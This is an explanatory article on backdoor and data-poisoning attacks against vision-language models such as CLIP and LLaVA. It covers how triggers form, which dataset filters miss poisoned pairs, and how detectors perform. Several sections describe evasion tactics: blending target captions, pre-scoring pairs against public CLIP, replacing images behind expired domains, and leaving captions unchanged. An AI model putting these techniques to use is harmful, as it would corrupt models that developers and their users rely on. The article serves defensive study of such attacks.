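# Backdoors planted through training images: why they can survive clean fine-tuning and pass data filters

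## How a trigger in training images becomes a hidden behaviour

A backdoor, also known as a trojan, is a behaviour that a machine-learning model picks up in training and shows only when its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small patch on a photograph, a barely visible overlay, or an everyday object. The model works normally on all other inputs, so routine testing seldom reveals the backdoor. Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers since about 2017.

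Vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, are a newer and in some ways easier target for backdoors. Their developers train them on many millions of captioned images from the web, mostly without human review. Someone who gets a few hundred altered images into the training data can plant a backdoor without access to the model. The two obvious remedies are to filter the data before training and to train the finished model further on clean data. How well either works depends largely on how the backdoor forms.

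### Models that match pictures with text

A contrastive image-text model scores how well a picture and a text go together. The best-known one is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector. The model scales every vector to length one and compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

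Training proceeds in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the mismatched combinations. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in this form:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
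$$

Here I and T are the image and text vectors, the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, and τ is the temperature, a learned number that sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The example below applies the formula to a batch of three pairs with invented similarities.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a parked red car" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
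| photo of the car | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| photo of the soup | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first sum goes along the rows. For the dog photo, it converts the three similarities into shares that add up to one, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the true caption's share. At a temperature of 0.07, the starting value Radford and colleagues used, that share is about 90% and the penalty is 0.11. A share of 100% would give a penalty of zero. The second sum does the same down the columns, comparing each caption with the three photos. The loss is the average of the six penalties.

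This calculation counts a text as correct for an image solely because the two arrived together, and no step checks that the caption is true. *Generative Models* (2026) likewise calls pairwise identity the sole source of supervision.

After training, the model can classify pictures into categories it never had labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose caption is most similar to the picture.

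### Models that write about pictures

A generative vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It usually has three parts. The image encoder, often taken from CLIP or a related model, turns the picture into vectors. The projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into inputs the language model can accept. The language model then writes text from the converted picture and the question, one word or word fragment at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the same sequence more generally as encoding, fusion and output generation.

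Developers seldom train all three parts from scratch. LLaVA, a widely copied open model from 2023, was trained with its image encoder frozen, meaning that the encoder's numbers did not change. Training first adjusted the projector alone, then the projector and the language model together. Other developers also unfreeze the encoder, or train only small add-on modules inside the language model. The choice matters because training cannot remove a backdoor from a part it does not change. According to Jain and colleagues, the main weakness of such encoders is what they inherit from earlier training. They are referring to adversarial weaknesses in general, but a backdoor in a borrowed encoder would be inherited the same way.

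A generative model learns by predicting the next token of a reference answer, so its loss differs from CLIP's, but an attacker can exploit it in much the same way. If training images with the trigger are regularly paired with answers containing a certain phrase, the model can lower its loss by predicting that phrase whenever the trigger appears.

### One poisoned pair, followed through training

A poisoned pair is a training image and its text, at least one of which the attacker has altered or chosen. For example, an attacker could add a small patch to a photo of a dog and change its caption to "a photo of a banana". Suppose this pair replaces the soup pair in the batch above, and the model already recognises dogs but has learned nothing yet about the patch. The patched photo then has a similarity of 0.30 with "a dog on a beach", and 0.10 with both the car caption and the banana caption.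 The loss is calculated with the banana caption as the correct one, but that caption's share is only about 5%. The penalty is therefore 2.97, about 27 times that of an ordinary pair.

Training therefore changes the encoders to bring the patched photo closer to the banana caption and push it away from "a dog on a beach", because that caption belongs to another dog photo in the batch.

A single pair like this would achieve little, because the model could memorise that one odd photograph. But other poisoned pairs show a patched bus or a patched kitchen, also with banana captions. Dogs, buses and kitchens appear in thousands of clean pairs too, with captions that fit them. The patch is the only visible feature that appears with a banana caption every time, so a change to the model that links the patch to bananas lowers the penalty on all the poisoned pairs at once.

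The change could in principle happen in either encoder. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, note that the text encoder might instead move the banana captions towards the patched images. They argue that when the captions vary in wording, moving the images is simpler, so the backdoor ends up in the image encoder.

Measurements of the vectors fit this account and show that, in a poisoned model, the trigger largely overrides what the picture shows. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with copies carrying a trigger. In a model trained on clean data, each photo and its copy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (converted from the distance they report). In the poisoned model the average was about 0.19, and the triggered copies formed a cluster separate from the originals. The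 poisoned model classified about 99% of triggered ImageNet pictures as bananas. Carlini and Terzis compared pairs of unrelated pictures and found a similarity of 0.78 when both carried the trigger, against roughly 0.1 when neither did.

The poisoned pairs have little effect on how the encoder handles clean pictures. If one training pair in ten thousand is poisoned and each batch holds 1,024 pairs, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. The rest of training still teaches the encoder to match ordinary dog photos with dog captions. Since those photos have no patch on them, the encoder can learn both associations. Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images in any of their poisoned models. Bansal and colleagues measured a small loss when they planted a backdoor in OpenAI's released CLIP. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from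 59.6% to 58.4%, while the share of triggered pictures classified as bananas rose from 0% to 94.6%. A buyer who tested only accuracy on ordinary pictures would probably have ignored the drop.

### The measures

These two percentages are called clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Bansal and colleagues exclude pictures of bananas from the ASR because "banana" would be the right answer for them. For a generative model, an attack succeeds if the answer contains what the attacker wanted.

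The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the total number of training pairs, so 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million make a rate of 0.01%. Persistence is how much of the attack success rate remains after later training. The success rate at release does not predict persistence, so a backdoor with a very high initial success rate may still have low persistence.

Academic groups can rarely afford to train on hundreds of millions of pairs. Bansal and colleagues trained models from scratch on 3 million pairs, and these reached a clean accuracy of only about 19%. Much of the evidence on poisoned pretraining comes from models of roughly that quality.

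### What the attacker controls

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker controls. A data-only attacker can add examples to the training set, for instance by posting images online or buying expired web domains that a dataset still links to, but cannot control how anyone trains on them. A training-control attacker trains the model and then offers it for download. This attacker chooses the data and can also change the training objective, for example to make the backdoor harder to remove.

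*CleanCLIP*'s attack on OpenAI's released model is a training-control attack. The attacker downloads a public model, trains it further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and puts it back on the web. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) also assumes full control of training. Its trigger is a concept that some pictures already contain, so the attack alters no pixels. A training-control attacker does not need the model's original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents two attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that put backdoors into image-to-text models without it.

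An attacker who controls training can do everything an attacker who only alters the data can do, and more. A backdoor that is durable because of a special training objective is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker can achieve by altering web images alone.

Attacks also differ in whether the caption fits the image. Anyone who looked at the dog with the banana caption would notice the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the caption fits the visible content, as when a triggered picture really does show a banana. This tends to work less well for the same number of poisoned pairs, perhaps because the model can link the caption to the fruit and has less need to link it to the patch. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, Bansal and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 83.6% for the clean-label version and 99.9% for the mismatched one.

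### How few poisoned pairs suffice

Attacks on supervised learning, in which a model trains on images with fixed class labels, generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the training data, according to Huang and colleagues. But in 2021, Carlini and Terzis reported that poisoning just 0.01% of the data could plant a working backdoor in CLIP models. They used 300 poisoned image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images.

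In the original experiments, attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded about 50% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, although later papers often cite that rate as though success were near certain. Huang and colleagues later reported 100% success at the same rate with the same type of image encoder, a ResNet-50, and Bansal and colleagues reported 95% with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million. The experiments differ in caption wording and length of training, among other things, so it is hard to say what explains the gap.

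The 0.01% poisoning rate also doesn't apply to all contrastive learning. Huang and colleagues list a patch attack on a vision transformer, a different type of image encoder, with 99.8% success at a rate of 0.1%, ten times higher. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed a rate of 0.5% for their attack on contrastive encoders to exceed 90% success, and presented this as an advance on earlier attacks of its type.

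Getting one particular picture misclassified takes far fewer poisoned pairs. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) distinguishes this kind of attack, called targeted data poisoning, from backdoors, which work on any picture that carries the trigger. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs out of 3 million.

The percentages may also be misleading to compare. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the size of the training set from 50,000 to 3 million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor kept its strength in training sets of up to a million and weakened in larger ones. Above some threshold, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter much more than their share of the training set, so adding more clean data is a weak defence. Three hundred in 50,000 is 0.6%, not far below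 the range for supervised learning, so part of the well-known contrast between 0.01% and 1% may reflect the size of web datasets.

Part of the sensitivity probably comes from the contrastive method, but the reasons are less well established than the effect. Carlini and Terzis cite earlier findings that models overfit their training data and that contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised ones, but they do not test whether either causes the sensitivity. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, argue that small manipulations can distort the whole arrangement of vectors because the model learns from similarity, with no explicit class boundaries. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on the form of the loss and has no experimental support.

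An attacker who poisons a supervised classifier can assign the wrong label directly, but one who poisons CLIP can only push an image's vector in some direction, and the classifier later built on those vectors may not assign the intended label. Carlini and Terzis found limited evidence of this. The trigger worked on some of their models in zero-shot classification, but it failed on a simple classifier trained on clean labelled images using the same image vectors.

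Model size had a clearer effect in their tests. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. They didn't have the budget to train anything larger.

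## What ordinary dataset filters check and what they let through

Dataset builders discard most image-text pairs collected from the web. They remove broken files, advertising banners, repeated pictures and captions unrelated to the image, because training on them wastes computing time and makes the model worse. Nobody designed these filters to find poisoned pairs, but a data-only attacker has to get past them.

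### Files, duplicates, unsafe content and wording

The checks that take the least computation look at the image file's size and dimensions. LAION-5B, a public collection of almost 6 billion image-text pairs released in 2022, leaves out images smaller than 5 kilobytes. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for comparing filtering methods, has a basic filter that keeps an image only if its shorter side exceeds 200 pixels and its longer side is less than three times the shorter one. Such rules remove icons, banners and tracking pixels. Adding a trigger to an ordinary photograph doesn't change its dimensions, and it changes the file size too little for these rules to detect. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger that covered about 0.5% of the image.

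Duplicate removal compares web addresses, file fingerprints or image vectors. Builders use it to save training time and to keep test images out of the training set. It would catch an attacker who uploaded one poisoned picture 300 times, but a backdoor forms more readily when the pictures differ in everything except the trigger. An attacker who alters photos already in the dataset is slightly more likely to be caught, since each altered copy resembles its original. But in a clean model, the vectors of the copy and the original have an average similarity of only about 0.8, so a filter that looks for nearly identical vectors would probably keep both.

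Unsafe-content classifiers estimate the probability that a picture is pornographic or violent, or that a caption is abusive. LAION-5B supplies such scores so that users can filter the data themselves, and DataComp removes the flagged pairs before release. A picture of a dog with a trigger patch and a banana caption contains nothing for these classifiers to flag. They would be more likely to catch an attack that teaches a model to write insults, because the training text has to contain the insults.

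Caption rules test length, language and sometimes vocabulary. LAION-5B drops captions of fewer than five characters, and DataComp's basic filter keeps only English captions of more than two words and more than five characters. "A photo of a banana" passes both. MetaCLIP, a recipe that Meta published in 2023, matches captions against a list of about 500,000 terms and limits the most common terms to roughly 20,000 pairs each. This should weaken some attacks by accident. If "banana" is over the limit, the sampling discards some of its pairs, both poisoned and clean, so fewer poisoned pairs remain. The attacker could compensate with more pairs or a rarer target word.

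### The similarity threshold

The image-text similarity threshold, often called CLIPScore filtering, is the check most likely to stop a poisoned pair. It scores each pair with an existing CLIP model and discards those whose cosine similarity is too low. Dataset builders use it to remove pairs whose captions are file names, prices or text from another part of the page.

LAION-5B set its CLIP similarity threshold at 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages, which removed about 90% of roughly 50 billion candidate pairs. The DataComp team's best filter instead kept the highest-scoring 30% of pairs and then applied a second test based on image content, which left 1.4 billion pairs out of 12.8 billion. Some newer pipelines replace OpenAI's CLIP with a model trained to score pairs, but they still score one pair at a time.

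The following example applies the LAION-5B threshold for English to three poisoned and three clean pairs. The similarities are invented.

| Image | Caption | Similarity | At 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, with trigger | "a photo of a banana" | 0.12 | removed |
| the same dog, with trigger | "a dog on a beach next to a banana" | 0.29 | kept |
| banana, with trigger | "a ripe banana on a table" | 0.33 | kept |
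| dog, clean | "a dog on a beach" | 0.30 | kept |
| lighthouse, clean | "the lighthouse near our hotel" | 0.29 | kept |
| dog, clean | "Bella's first holiday" | 0.24 | removed |

The filter removes the picture of a dog captioned only as a banana. The caption that mentions both a dog and a banana is half right, so its vector stays fairly close to the picture's. The clean-label banana picture scores highest in the table because its caption is true.

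Raising the threshold to 0.30 would remove the dog-and-banana caption, but also the lighthouse caption. The threshold would have to exceed 0.33 to remove the clean-label banana, and that would also remove every clean pair in the table. At 0.28, the filter already removes a truthful caption because CLIP cannot match the name Bella to the dog in the picture. At the scale of LAION-5B, where nine in ten pairs have already been removed, a stricter threshold would also narrow the dataset to plainly described pictures.

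Because OpenAI's CLIP is public, attackers can score their own pairs and post only those that pass. They may also be able to change a picture after the check. LAION-5B and DataComp distribute links to images, so someone who buys an expired web domain can replace the picture behind a link that has already been scored. The filter also relies on the scoring model having no backdoor. If a dataset builder scored pairs using a CLIP model with the banana backdoor, the dog picture with the trigger would match "a photo of a banana" very well.

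### Measured results for wrong captions

In 2023 Yang, He and colleagues, who had developed poisoning attacks on image-text encoders, proposed countering poison by removing image-text pairs with low similarity before training. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a CLIPScore filter on 19 attacks, which they reproduced from the original papers or code. The table below lists seven of them. CBV is a clean-label attack by Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026). VL-Trojan, TrojVLM and Shadowcast target generative models. Shadowcast needs no trigger and teaches a model to mistake one concept for another.

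| Attack | Text in the poisoned pairs | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' attack | belongs to another kind of image | 99.7% | 4.7% |
| Carlini and Terzis's patch | names the target instead of the content | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| VL-Trojan | answer chosen by the attacker | 96.6% | 4.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | original caption with the target blended in | 26.3% | 4.9% |
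| CBV | original caption, unchanged | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| TrojVLM | accurate answer with a phrase added | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Shadowcast | fits what the picture appears to show | 0% | 5.2% |

The two percentage columns show the shares of poisoned and clean pairs that the filter removes (its true and false positive rates). A filter that picked pairs at random would remove about 5% of both. This filter does barely better than that on CBV and TrojVLM, and it does worse on Shadowcast, because the images and text in Shadowcast's poisoned pairs match better than those in many clean pairs.

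The filter removed more than 93% of the poisoned pairs in six of the 19 attacks and no more than 26.3% in the other thirteen. One of the six results is doubtful. For BadCLIP, the predecessor of BadCLIP++, Li and colleagues report 97.7% in this comparison but only 2% in a separate analysis of similarity scores, at nearly the same false positive rate.

An ordinary similarity filter removes nearly all the poisoned image-caption pairs in the attack by Carlini and Terzis, most of which have plainly wrong captions. This contradicts the common claim that standard data filtering is ineffective against the attack because its poisoned pairs are plausible. Kuniyilh and Machacy make this claim without citing any measurement.

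Removing 97.4% would leave about 8 of the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis used. If the remaining pairs were as effective as the removed ones, an attacker would need to post about 11,500 for 300 to pass the filter. The remaining pairs may well be less effective, because a wrong caption is most likely to pass when it happens to suit the picture. A threshold that removes 5% of the clean data is therefore a substantial obstacle to crude attacks.

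The share of poisoned pairs a filter removes is an imperfect guide to the protection it gives. ToxicTextCLIP attacks CLIP through the wording of captions. The filter removed 93.7% of its poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate on the model trained on the remaining data fell by only 46 percentage points. With PoisonedEncoder, an attack originally designed for models trained on images alone, the filter removed just 18.2% of the poisoned pairs, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. To know which case applies to them, dataset builders would need to measure attack success on the trained model, which they can't do without knowing the trigger.

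Li and colleagues ran the filter at a mild setting, as a baseline for their own detector. Most of their tests on CLIP-type models used 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, which its makers had already cleaned. LAION-5B's threshold removed a much larger share of much messier data. A threshold that strict would presumably also remove more of the BadCLIP++ pairs, unless the attacker had scored them in advance.

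### The price of a less obvious caption

Attackers can try to pass the threshold by making the caption fit the image better, but this tends to weaken the backdoor. Liang and colleagues measured this effect by further training OpenAI's released CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. The older BadCLIP attack, which replaces each poisoned image's caption with a description of the target, such as "a photo of a banana", had a success rate of 98.81%. When they changed only the captions, inserting the target description into the original text instead of replacing it, the success rate fell to 63.22%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 58.6%.

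Liang and colleagues attribute the fall to the original text, which dominates the meaning of the blended caption. In the earlier example of a batch with a patched dog, the caption "a photo of a banana" received about 5% of the share and a contrastive loss penalty of 2.97. Replacing it with the dog-and-banana caption from the table above, which has a similarity of 0.29, raises the caption's share to about 45% and lowers the penalty to 0.80, with the rest of the batch unchanged. For a clean-label banana picture with a similarity of 0.33, the penalty is only 0.07. The model already scores that picture and its caption as a good match, so training on the pair changes the model little.

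Stealth and strength therefore conflict because the filter and the training loss both measure similarity. A pair that scores well with the filter also produces a small loss, so it does little to teach the model the trigger. The conflict is sharpest when the victim model starts from one much like the model used for filtering, as in this experiment. A model trained from scratch has not yet learned what dogs or bananas look like, so even a true caption produces a large loss at first.

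Liang and colleagues brought the attack success rate back up to 91.82% by redesigning the trigger so that triggered pictures form a tight group close to real pictures of the target. They then chose which pairs to poison, preferring those whose blended captions as a group lay close to the target description, and reached 98.92%. They got both results before adding any control over training, so an attacker who can only change the data could in principle do the same. Because they chose the pairs after redesigning the trigger, the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of pairs would have achieved without the new trigger.

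This attacker still had an advantage that others might lack, having tuned the trigger on the same public CLIP model that the victim then trained. Knowing the exact model seems to help, but the attack does not depend on it. When Liang and colleagues used the poisoned pairs on other models without retuning, the attack success rate was 98.74% on another version of CLIP and between 77% and 86% on three models of different design.

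In the test by Li and colleagues, the similarity filter removed about a quarter of the BadCLIP++ pairs, five times the rate for clean pairs, so blending the captions does not fully hide the poisoned pairs. But training on the filtered data lowered the attack success rate by only 4.6 percentage points. Liang and colleagues tested detectors built to find poisoned data but did not try a plain threshold.

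### Leaving the caption alone

CBV avoids the caption problem by leaving every caption unchanged. Guo and colleagues designed it for generative vision-language models and assume the attacker can only publish a poisoned dataset and wait for others to train on it. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, redraws part of each chosen picture. The new picture still looks like what the caption describes, but an image encoder finds features in it that it shares with a picture carrying the trigger. A model trained on these pictures can then learn to associate those features with the caption. CBV changes only the region most important for recognising the picture, because earlier clean-label methods often left visible specks in the background.

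Guo and colleagues tested four open models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-2.5-VL and InstructBLIP) on describing pictures and answering questions about them. In the main experiments, a picture of people containing the trigger was meant to make the model write about dogs.

| Attack type | Success, describing pictures | Success, answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| CBV, captions unchanged | 84–88% | 84–86% |
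| Four attacks with altered text | 88–95% | 88–94% |
| Shadowcast, also with altered text | 56–58% | 63–66% |
| Five older clean-label attacks | 7–15% | 5–14% |

CBV scores a few percentage points lower than most attacks that alter the text. The older clean-label attacks come from image and video classification, where the picture only has to suggest a class. Guo and colleagues argue that they fail here because a description depends on much more of the picture's content. They rate CBV's effect on normal performance as negligible, but in their figures LLaVA's accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures fell from 78.2% to 74.9%. Several of the attacks that alter the text lowered accuracy at least as much.

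CBV also requires poisoning a large share of the training data. The main results use a poisoning rate of 5%, and at 2% the attack success rate on LLaVA was about 60%. Someone who publishes a small fine-tuning dataset, the case Guo and colleagues consider, could realistically reach these rates, but someone trying to poison a crawl of billions of web pages could not.

Their evidence of stealth is about how the images look. They show poisoned images next to the originals and the output of other attacks, and they report two standard measures of visual similarity. One of these, SSIM, compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.71 for CBV, against 0.55 when the redrawing was not limited to one region. A score of 0.71 means the image has changed noticeably, but the aim was an image that looks natural by itself, and a dataset builder normally has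 no original to compare it with.

Neither measure takes the caption into account. Guo and colleagues argue that an unchanged caption would pass an image-text similarity filter, but they did not run one. It may not pass, because CBV uses CLIP to steer the redrawing towards the triggered picture and its description. The new image could end up far enough from its own caption for a CLIP-based filter to flag it, even if no human would notice the mismatch.

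The 7.6% that Li and colleagues measured suggests that it does not. But their version of CBV hardly worked as an attack. Its success rate was 4.4% before any filtering, compared with more than 80% in the original experiments. Perhaps their poisoned pictures contained too little of the trigger's features to affect either the model or the filter. It is still unproven that a working version of CBV can evade the similarity threshold.

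Shadowcast provides firmer evidence that matching text gets poisoned pairs past the threshold. In the reproduction by Li and colleagues, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The filter removed none of its poisoned pairs, and filtering lowered its success rate by 0.17 percentage points. Shadowcast has no trigger, so this is evidence about poisoning in general and only indirectly about backdoors.

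### Small errors in long texts

Similarity filters often miss poisoned pairs with altered text, although Guo and colleagues also assume that the alteration makes them easy to detect. TrojVLM adds a fixed phrase to otherwise accurate answers in the training text, and the filter removed only 6.6% of its pairs. TokenSwap trains a model to name the right objects but get the relations between them wrong. The filter removed 6.3% of its pairs, compared with 3.9% of the clean ones.

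The likely reason is that CLIP condenses the whole text into a single vector. One wrong phrase in a long description changes that vector very little. CLIP also reads only the first 77 tokens, so a phrase near the end of a long answer may not affect the score. Developers often fine-tune generative models on such long answers. Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on this kind of training. The filter caught most of the poisoned pairs in one attack, VL-Trojan, and no more than 13.2% in any of the others.

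Li and colleagues attribute these results to a more general weakness. A similarity score measures each pair separately, while a backdoor comes from many pairs that push the model in the same direction. The attack depends on how often the attacker's pattern recurs and how consistently the pairs reinforce it, and a limit on how odd any one pair may look restricts neither. To test this, they examined the scores of five attacks with success rates between 70% and 100%. At a threshold that would discard 5% of clean pairs, CLIP similarity caught at most 13% of the poisoned ones. Typical Shadowcast pairs scored somewhat lower than typical clean pairs, but the lowest scores, the only ones a threshold removes, belonged mostly to clean pictures with bad captions.

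## Detectors built to find poisoned image-text pairs

Detectors designed for poisoned data use evidence beyond the individual image-text pair. Some compare each pair with many others in the dataset. Others train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it handles each pair. Both approaches take more computation than applying a similarity threshold. Published results for the same detector can range from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

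### Local density

Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the whole suspect dataset. The model learns any backdoor in it and groups triggered pictures in a separate cluster, where a detector can find them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. A poisoned picture in such a sample is therefore usually the only one, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean pairs.

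The simplest version of the detector measures the distance from an image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample, called the k-distance. But some clean pictures also lie in thinly populated regions. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
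$$

Here q is the point being scored and NN is the set of its k nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that the region around q is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours, and a high score means that q is more isolated than they are. The example below uses five invented points on a line, with k = 2.

| Point | Position | Two nearest neighbours | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
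| A, clean | 0 | B, C | 2 | 2 |
| B, clean | 1 | A, C | 1 | 0.75 |
| C, clean | 2 | B, D | 1 | 0.75 |
| D, clean | 3 | C, B | 2 | 2 |
| P, poisoned | 8 | D, C | 6 | 4.5 |

For P, the two ratios are 6/2 and 6/1, which average 4.5. The clean points at the edges, A and D, also score above 1, so a strict threshold would remove them too.

The method can fail when poisoned points have each other as neighbours. With two more poisoned points at 8.5 and 9, the three score 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, lower than the scores of A and D. A larger k helps because the k nearest neighbours of a poisoned point then include clean points. With k = 3, the distance to the third-nearest neighbour is at least 5 for each poisoned point and at most 3 for each clean one.

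Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the poisoning rate of a patch attack. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. With k at 16, the AUC of SLOF stayed above 99.8% up to a poisoning rate of 5% but fell to 63% at a rate of 10%. Raising k to 256 increased it to 99.99%. They consider such poisoning rates unrealistic for web data, citing an estimate that poisoning even 0.1% of a web-scale dataset would cost about $10,000. Such rates are more realistic for small fine-tuning datasets.

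A refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio in the formula to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points grows with distance from that neighbour. The table gives DAO's results on Conceptual Captions for two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The last column shows the share of clean pairs a defender would lose by setting the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the poison.

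| Encoder | Attack | Poisoning rate | AUC | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | patch | 0.01% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 97.1% | 11.5% |
| ResNet-50 | three triggers, different targets | 0.1% | 98.8% | 4.3% |
| Vision transformer | patch | 0.1% | 95.3% | 30.3% |
| Vision transformer | faint overlay | 0.1% | 84.5% | 71.7% |
| Vision transformer | patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 70.8% | 79.8% |

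A detector whose AUC looks excellent can still discard many clean pairs. Because many links had expired, the dataset held only 2.3 million pairs, 230 of them poisoned at a rate of 0.01%. Catching 95% of those in the first row means removing about 219 poisoned pairs and some 6,400 clean ones. A defender could accept that, but not losing 72% of the data to catch the faint overlay with a vision transformer. For that attack, the plain k-distance did far better than DAO and lost only 0.07% of the clean pairs.

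Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 for detection and then training any other encoder on the cleaned data. This is reasonable, since the defender chooses the model, but their retraining tests all used a ResNet-50. Detection performance also varied with the dataset. The AUC was about 90% for the clean-label attack on the larger Conceptual 12M collection, and 94% for the ordinary patch on RedCaps, a collection of Reddit posts.

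Scoring Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, not counting the time to train the model that supplies the vectors. That training took roughly 100 processor-hours, or about a day on the same four processors. After scoring, the defender has to train again on the cleaned data, so the full procedure takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Two older detectors from supervised learning were slower and less reliable. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples with the lowest training loss, on the assumption that a model learns a trigger faster than anything else. But in contrastive training, the loss on a pair also depends on the other pairs in its batch. Its AUC on the ResNet-50 patch attack was 28%, worse than chance. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output as the whole. Its AUC was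 97% on the patch attack but only 49% on the clean-label version, and it took 11.2 hours.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and training a new model from scratch lowered the attack success rate to below 1% for seven of nine attacks, including the patch attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to zero. Clean accuracy dropped by about one percentage point at most, partly because many of the removed pairs were useless. For example, some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

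Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. They added the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the training loss, so that training pushed those pictures towards normal density. Detection did not get worse. They argue that an attacker would have to make a picture look normal in every possible random sample, which is computationally infeasible. The experiment lets the attacker control training but keeps the trigger a plain patch. An attacker could instead design the trigger so that triggered pictures land among real pictures of the target, which is roughly how BadCLIP++ works.

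### An accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions

When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on the original Conceptual Captions, with no poison added, the highest scores included a group of nearly identical pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The group contains 798 image-text pairs, about 0.03% of the dataset and more than twice as many as the original CLIP attack used. Nobody seems to have planted them. Stock-image sites often publish many small variations of one picture with the same text, and a training set that includes them all has the same structure as a poisoned one.

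To check whether models had learned a backdoor from these pictures, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make any image match the cake caption more closely. They tested their own model, trained on Conceptual Captions, and a ResNet-50 released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP. The patterns they recovered had attack success rates of 92.4% on the first model and 98.9% on the second when added to ImageNet photos.

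A search of this kind can find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor. As a control, the researchers ran it twice for "a photo of great white shark" and got success rates of 45% and 13%. The gap between the shark and cake results supports their interpretation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake searches started from one of the cake pictures. The model may match the resulting pattern to a cake caption partly because it recognises the cake. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on Conceptual 12M, whereas the 798 copies were counted in the smaller dataset. There is good evidence that repeated web images can act like a trigger, but weaker evidence that this OpenCLIP model learned a backdoor from those copies.

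The cake pictures show that a defender cannot tell from an outlier score whether an image-text pair was planted deliberately. The defender may still want to remove pairs that form an accidental trigger, since someone who discovered it could use it like a planted one.

### Questions, predictions and attention

VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser), published in 2024, checks whether an image and its text contradict each other. A language model turns the caption or label into questions about the picture, such as "Is there a banana in the image?" A generative vision-language model answers them from the picture alone, and a language model compares those answers with the ones the text implies. VDC removes the pair if too few answers match. For the patched dog captioned "a photo of a banana", nearly every answer would contradict the caption. If the caption were "a dog on a beach next to a banana", the answers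 about the dog and the beach would match, and only the one about the banana would not.

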